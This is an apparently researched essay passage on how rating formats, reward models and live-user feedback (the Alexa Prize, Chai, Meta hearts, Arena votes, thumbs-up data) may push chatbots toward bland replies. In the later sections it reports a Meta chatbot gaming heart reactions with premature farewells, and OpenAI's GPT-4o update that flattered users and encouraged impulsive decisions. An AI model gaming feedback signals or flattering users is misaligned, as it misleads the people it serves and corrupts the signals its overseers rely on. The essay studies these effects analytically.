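Bansal and colleagues had different people supply the ratings and the comparisons, whereas Wang and colleagues, at Nvidia, had the same annotators do both. Each annotator saw a prompt with two replies, scored each reply on several qualities, including helpfulness, and then chose the better reply and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both replies as invalid but couldn't call them equal. Three to five annotators judged most pairs.

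The two kinds of label agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness scores. But when two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Ratings on a short scale therefore failed to capture many preferences, as they did for BlenderBot with and without a minimum length. If the annotators preferred the more specific reply in some of these ties, training a reward model on the scores alone would have left that preference out.

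This design controls for differences between annotators, but it can't show what happens when an annotator sees only one reply. The annotators could see both replies when they scored them, which may be one reason the labels agreed so well.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of label, using the same base model. On RewardBench, the best model trained on scores got 93.0% and the best one trained on comparisons alone got 92.7%. The ordinary Bradley–Terry version got only 91.5%, because it ignored how strong each preference was. The better version multiplied the training loss for each pair by m:

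loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Training first on scores and then on comparisons worked best, at 93.7%.

They conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the training uses all the information in them. That seems right for RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model can pick correct, safe and helpful replies over worse ones. But RewardBench doesn't test for blandness, and the scores tended to hide differences between two acceptable replies, such as one being blander than the other.

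The comparison data also leave out many of the pairs that would matter most. The researchers dropped the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most, then the 22% of the remaining tasks whose average preference rounded to zero. Pairs on which people's tastes differ, as in the example where everyone's second choice was "That's great!", were probably among those removed. The reward model still has to score such replies, but it learns how to do so from other pairs.

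### What annotators were told to reward

The guidelines for these comparisons rank four considerations in order: following instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. None of them covers whether a reply is specific to the user. Incomplete answers count as less correct, which should penalise an empty reply to a factual question. When a question has no definite answer, annotators are told to prefer the reply that expresses uncertainty.

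Under the rules, annotators should choose the shorter of two otherwise equal replies. This could favour bland replies to casual messages. The user who repaired her grandmother's sewing machine gave no instructions, and neither "That's great! You must be so happy." nor the question about the drive belt is incorrect, badly formatted or unclear. An annotator who follows the rules literally would therefore choose "That's great!". This preference should count only as "slightly better", so the weighted loss would give it a third of the weight of a strong preference.

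Annotators seem to have cared a lot about content. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the annotators' written reasons, and 63.7% of the reasons concerned how informative the replies were, while only 2.7% concerned how engaging they were and 1.0% how entertaining. "Vague" was among the 500 most common words in the reasons, so some annotators treated vagueness as a fault without being told to.

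When annotators are asked to label specificity separately, they don't have to notice it unprompted. Google trained LaMDA on labels of this kind. As with GenericBot's scores, the developer can then choose how heavily to penalise bland replies by changing the weight on specificity. When raters give a single score for overall quality, they weigh specificity against other qualities themselves, and nobody knows what weight they used.

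Some early systems combined crowdworkers' labels with other signals. MILABOT, which Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, collected candidate replies from many smaller systems, including templates and neural networks. It used crowdsourced data and conversations with real users to learn which candidate to send. In tests with users it did significantly better than many competing systems, but we can't tell from this result how the crowdworkers rated generic replies, because the chatbot had also learned from users.

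### From reward model to chatbot

A biased reward model causes harm only if the bias reaches the chatbot. The best evidence that this happens concerns length.

Wang and colleagues trained the same chatbot, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with three methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. PPO and REINFORCE, both reinforcement-learning algorithms, used the researchers' best reward model to score new replies.

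| Training | Average reply, in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 1,729 |
| DPO, three versions | 1,497 to 1,515 |
| PPO with the reward model | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE with the reward model | 2,200 |

Training the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using DPO, made replies about 13% shorter, while REINFORCE made them 27% longer. The comparisons alone therefore don't seem to have taught the chatbot to write more. The extra length probably came from the reward model or the reinforcement learning, but the experiment can't separate the two. The reward model had also learned from the helpfulness scores, which DPO didn't use.

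Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text was useful, because the chatbot that wrote longer replies also did much better on a benchmark that adjusts for length. But another language model judged the replies on that benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would find them padded.

A second example comes from Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained a small reward model, PrefBERT, on about 19,000 ratings from 1 to 5, and compared it with GRM-Llama-3B, a model twenty times larger trained on Skywork comparisons. GRM-Llama-3B appears to be one of the four reward models in the vagueness test. They used each model to train a chatbot with 3 billion parameters, and GPT-4 rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.99 out of 5. But human evaluators found that the chatbot trained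 with GRM-Llama-3B tended to give long, overly wordy replies.

This doesn't show that ratings make better labels than comparisons, because the two reward models also differed in size and training data, and PrefBERT scored each reply against a reference answer. A vague or generic reply would probably score poorly simply because it didn't resemble the reference. That could be useful when a good reference exists, but a specific reply that took a different approach might score poorly too.

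The algorithm in that study, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also shows how a small bias can have a large effect. The chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, and the strength of the training signal for a reply with reward r is

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

If the chatbot writes four replies and three get a reward of 0.70 while a vaguer one gets 0.71, the vague reply's advantage (A) is about 1.7, the same as if it had scored 0.90 and the others 0.10. When replies are otherwise about equally good, even a slight bias towards vagueness therefore affects the chatbot's training as much as a large difference in quality would. Calculating A this way also magnifies random errors in the reward, but unlike a consistent bias, these tend to cancel out over many prompts.

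A reward model could also make a chatbot more uniform if its scores depend too little on who is asking. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this with sets of four replies in different styles, each matched to a version of the request that called for it. For instance, one request was for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another was for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that ignored these differences would pick the right reply 25% of the time, and the best of the 24 models tested did so 49% of the time. A chatbot trained with such a reward model might well give similar answers to both requests, but the study didn't train one, and language models wrote the requests and replies.

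### Tested and inferred links

A rating protocol makes a chatbot bland only if it leads people's labels to favour bland replies, a reward model learns that preference, and training or filtering with the reward model passes it on to the chatbot. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but mostly with properties other than blandness.

Most of the evidence that the protocol affects how people judge bland replies comes from evaluations of older chatbots. The studies that compared label formats for training found that ratings hide some preferences, but didn't check whether those preferences were for more specific replies.

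The evidence that labels affect reward models is stronger. Training reward models on 1,000 additional examples in which vague replies lost made them choose vague replies much less often. Labels can therefore reduce a reward model's preference for vague replies, but the original preference probably didn't come from people's labels. No study has trained one reward model on human ratings and another on human comparisons and then tested both on generic replies.

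The experiments show that reward models can change which replies a chatbot sends and how long they are, but it is an inference that they also make replies more generic. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to measuring blandness in a reward model, but they did not train a chatbot with that model before or after repairing it.

A single experiment could test whether the kind of human label affects how often a reward model favours generic replies. Researchers would collect specific and generic replies of similar length to the same messages, including some messages that call for a generic reply. One group of people would rate the replies and another would compare them, and researchers would train otherwise identical reward models on the two sets of labels. Each model would then score the same set of new drafts, and a third group would count how many of its top-scoring drafts could have answered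 a different message just as well.

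## Ratings and behaviour of live users

Paid raters keep reading dull replies because the task requires it. People who use a chatbot for their own reasons can leave when it bores them, so their ratings and behaviour might penalise blandness more heavily. But people also leave because they are busy or already have what they need. A star rating or a heart doesn't record what the user liked.

### Ratings in the Alexa Prize

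In 2017, Amazon ran the Alexa Prize, a competition in which sixteen university teams built chatbots for casual spoken conversation. When a user asked the voice assistant Alexa to chat, Amazon connected them to a random chatbot without naming it. Afterwards, Alexa asked, "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?", and the user answered with a rating from 1 to 5 stars. Like ACUTE-Eval's question about a long conversation, this question is about a future conversation, but the person answering has just talked to the chatbot themselves.

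Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, reject the Turing test partly because it would encourage bland replies that are plausible but contain little information. The user ratings were very noisy, with a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, compared with 2 for an even split between 1 and 5 stars. Even so, an average of 10,000 such ratings would have a standard error of only 0.015 stars.

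Amazon also recruited over 2,000 Alexa users to rate conversations for engagement. The table shows how average ratings correlated with other measures of the chatbots.

| Measure | Ordinary users | Recruited raters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incoherent replies | −0.88 | −0.82 |
| Median length of conversation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Consecutive turns on one subject | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Number of different topic keywords | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

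Annotators marked replies as incoherent if they considered them incorrect, irrelevant or inappropriate, and a bland reply such as "That's great!" avoids most of these faults. The number of topic keywords is the closest of these measures to specificity, and it hardly correlated with ratings (0.07). But if each correlation compares the sixteen chatbots, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.44 to 0.55. The measure also covers all of a chatbot's conversations together, so a chatbot could score well and still answer many users vaguely.

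Ordinary users, who chatted for their own reasons, gave an average of 3.0 stars, while recruited raters gave 2.4. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that people judge more harshly when they look for engagement. The two groups also had different instructions, so their reasons for chatting may not fully explain the gap. Their average ratings correlated at 0.93, so the recruited raters mostly gave lower scores but ranked the chatbots in much the same order. People who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice gave an average of 2.8. They may have begun to tire of it, but people who come back may also differ from those who don't.

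### Learned comparisons in place of ratings

Individual ratings are much less reliable than averages. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, examined 3,608 conversations about films between Alexa users and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 competition. Users gave five stars to 44% of them. An expert read 50 of the five-star conversations and thought 27 deserved four stars or fewer. In one five-star conversation, the chatbot repeatedly failed to catch a film title until the user told it to stop. When so many ratings are at the top of the scale, a pleasant but empty conversation can easily get the same score as an interesting one.

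Two researchers then compared 403 pairs of these conversations. For each pair, they chose the conversation that would make them more likely to come back if they were the user. Their choices contradicted the users' ratings in about a third of pairs. They disagreed with the ratings in 45% of pairs when the ratings differed by one star and in 16% when they differed by four.

Liang and colleagues wanted a program that could make these comparisons without relying on experts each time. They trained theirs, CMADE, in three steps:

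1. The program learns to tell real conversations from copies in which a random line replaces one of the originals.
2. It replaces each rating with the average for the 50 most similar conversations, and learns to predict which of two conversations has the higher average.
3. It estimates how much each user's rating helps or hurts when predicting the experts' choices on 200 pairs, discards the harmful ratings, and trains again on the rest.

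On the remaining 203 pairs, CMADE matched the experts' judgements 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a similar network trained directly on users' raw ratings. Both figures exclude pairs on which the experts couldn't decide.

The program may not have learned what users liked, though. The third step treats ratings that conflict with the experts' choices as noise, so if users enjoyed bland conversations and the experts didn't, it would tend to discard the users' opinions. The experts also weren't in the conversations themselves and had to guess whether somebody else would return. The first step may instead favour blandness, because a program that learns to spot misplaced lines is unlikely to penalise "That's great!", which fits almost anywhere. Liang and colleagues didn't measure specificity, so nobody can tell which effect was larger.

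In a case study of 100 conversations from a later competition, Finch and Choi tried to find out which of their proposed dimensions, including informativeness, mattered to users. One of the two researchers scored each conversation on these dimensions, but the expert scores differed so much from the users' ratings that Finch and Choi drew no firm conclusion.

### Conversation length and return visits

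Live users provide evidence through their behaviour as well as their ratings. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with fictional characters, and its researchers used what people did after a reply as labels for a reward model. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) counted a reply as engaging if the user kept writing after it. A second label recorded whether the user pressed a button to ask for a different reply. With either label, the reward model chose the best of several drafts, usually four.

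The researchers assigned new users to different versions of a chatbot and followed them for thirty days. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

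Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Predicting continuation made conversations much longer but did less to bring people back, so conversation length and retention aren't interchangeable measures of chatbot quality. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, found a similar mismatch. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and those with the most sessions had shorter ones. That study is correlational, whereas Chai's test compared separate groups of users.

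Neither of Chai's labels specifically measures blandness. A user who asks for another reply may have found the first one dull, nonsensical or out of character. The continuation label rewards any reply that gets an answer, including a generic question such as "What music do you like?", and it penalises a good reply to "See you tomorrow!" because the conversation ends there. Conversations also became 3% shorter when the researchers delayed replies by one second, so their length depends on more than the text.

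Star ratings on the app suggest that avoiding bad replies did more to lengthen conversations than finding excellent ones. Reward models trained to predict whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while one trained to predict the maximum of four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Avoiding bad replies could favour safe, bland ones. But 84% of ratings were four stars, so the difference between three and four stars may have reflected a user's generosity more than the quality of the reply.

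Irvine and colleagues trained their chatbot on novels because, in their experience, ordinary dialogue data produced bland replies. They give no measurements to support this. Their paper also has placeholders such as "X%" where results should be, which is a reason for caution about its finer details.

### Love reactions at Meta

Meta's chatbot shows how user reactions can reward stock replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a Love reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They chose this reaction partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. After they adjusted for some differences in how people used the chatbot, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher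 odds of being active that week.

Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers made a training set of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and treated every reply without a heart as a negative example. A useful answer that the user read and acted on but didn't give a heart therefore counted the same as a useless one.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on the Love reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from reward models trained on annotators' labels. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

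| Version | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Love reward | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate weight | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| High weight | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The increase in hearts was statistically significant for both versions, though the test treated every prompt as independent. People who give hearts may give several, which would make the results less certain than they look. The 28% increase also amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

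The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also learned to end conversations too soon. When a user greeted it partway through a conversation, one of its replies with a high Love score was that it had been nice chatting and that it hoped the user had a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues explain that people often use a heart to close a conversation, and that in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one.

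This is the closest any of these live tests comes to showing that users' reactions reward generic replies, because a farewell like that could end almost any conversation. But farewells with the word "bye" probably account for little of the gain. If messages with "bye" got hearts at twice the average rate in the live test too, the extra "bye" messages would explain only about 7% of the increase. Most of it presumably came from the warmer tone or from other stock closings. Cheerful replies can also be specific. One of the highest-scoring replies the paper prints is a pep talk about leaving "the thug life", which would make little sense in most conversations.

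Helpfulness scores may have fallen because the annotators whose choices trained the helpfulness reward model cared more about content than the users who gave hearts did. Han and colleagues found that the two rewards were generally positively correlated, so the scores could also have fallen without any real conflict between the two groups, because putting more weight on one reward leaves less room to improve the other. They propose applying the Love reward only to replies that already score well for helpfulness, which might allow "Bye!" where the user expects it and block it elsewhere.

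Length didn't explain the extra hearts, since replies became 2% shorter with the high weight and only 1% longer with the moderate one. The researchers didn't report whether more people came back, so the test can't show whether the cheerful farewells pleased users for long.

### Public votes on Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena) write their own prompts and compare replies from two anonymous models. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), they pick the reply they found more helpful. However, many visitors may come to test models rather than because they need an answer.

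Arena's operators have tried to separate the effect of style from the rest of a reply's quality. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style to the Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + γz))),

where s is a model's strength, z is the difference in length between the two replies, and γ is the effect of length. To calculate z, LMSYS divides the difference by the combined length and then normalises the result. Before normalising, replies of 500 and 510 words would differ by 0.01, while the 7-word bland reply about the sewing machine and the 17-word reply about the drive belt would differ by 0.42.

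With formatting also included, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, a reply one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the models are otherwise equal. This effect is modest, but adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place, Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

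This adjustment removes the advantage a model gains by padding generic replies. But specific replies are often longer because they contain more, and the adjustment may attribute part of their advantage to length, so it doesn't necessarily make the ranking better at penalising blandness. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may be correlated and hopes to run randomised tests of the effect of length.

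Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the analysis to emojis and tone. A language model sorted replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative replies beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Voters seem to penalise a flat tone. But tone is separate from specificity, since a generic reply such as "That's great!" is positive and a specific question about a drive belt may be neutral.

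These preferences became the subject of a public dispute in April 2025, after Meta submitted to LMArena a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the released version to the site and changed its rules. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the customised model's replies were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The customised model also lost places once LMArena adjusted for style and sentiment.

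The dispute suggests that developers can tailor a chatbot's style to live votes, but it doesn't show whether the customised replies were more generic, since a long, cheerful reply may or may not contain useful details. The style adjustment is also observational, so the customised model may have dropped in the rankings partly because its good replies tended to be long and enthusiastic.

### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

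In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time, because the update had made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. For this update, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

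OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the new reward probably contributed to the problem. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

Before the launch, a small number of users tried the model in OpenAI's live testing, which measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, a problem the live measures missed, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive results from users.

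The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks these changes, which each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to weaken the main reward that had limited flattery. It hasn't published a test of the thumbs data alone, so its account is evidence that user feedback can reward flattery, but doesn't show how much it did so in this case. Flattery can also be specific. A chatbot could praise the user with the sewing machine for diagnosing a worn drive belt, and that reply would fit very few other conversations.

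### Whether live users penalise blandness

Live users could penalise dull replies and still reward generic ones. Suppose the same user instead gets the reply "Wow, you're so talented! What an amazing achievement!", which would suit news of a new job equally well. Live users would probably prefer this to "That's nice" because it is warmer, longer and more flattering. Some might even prefer it to a neutral question about the drive belt.

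Evidence that live users penalise a lack of specific content is much weaker. The best candidate is Chai's data on requests for another reply. A user who asks for one has rejected the first reply in the context of the conversation, and a chatbot trained to avoid replies that users rejected this way kept more of its users. But Irvine and colleagues didn't check how many of the rejected replies were generic.

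No 2026 study appears to measure how generic replies are and relate this to live users' votes, reactions or return visits, and the older studies don't either. Some of the necessary data exists, however. Chai Research released 50 million partial conversations, with records of which replies users asked to replace and how many messages followed. Researchers could label the generic replies and see how often users rejected them, but would need to compare replies to similar messages, because a user who writes only "ok" is likely to get a generic reply and may be about to leave anyway.
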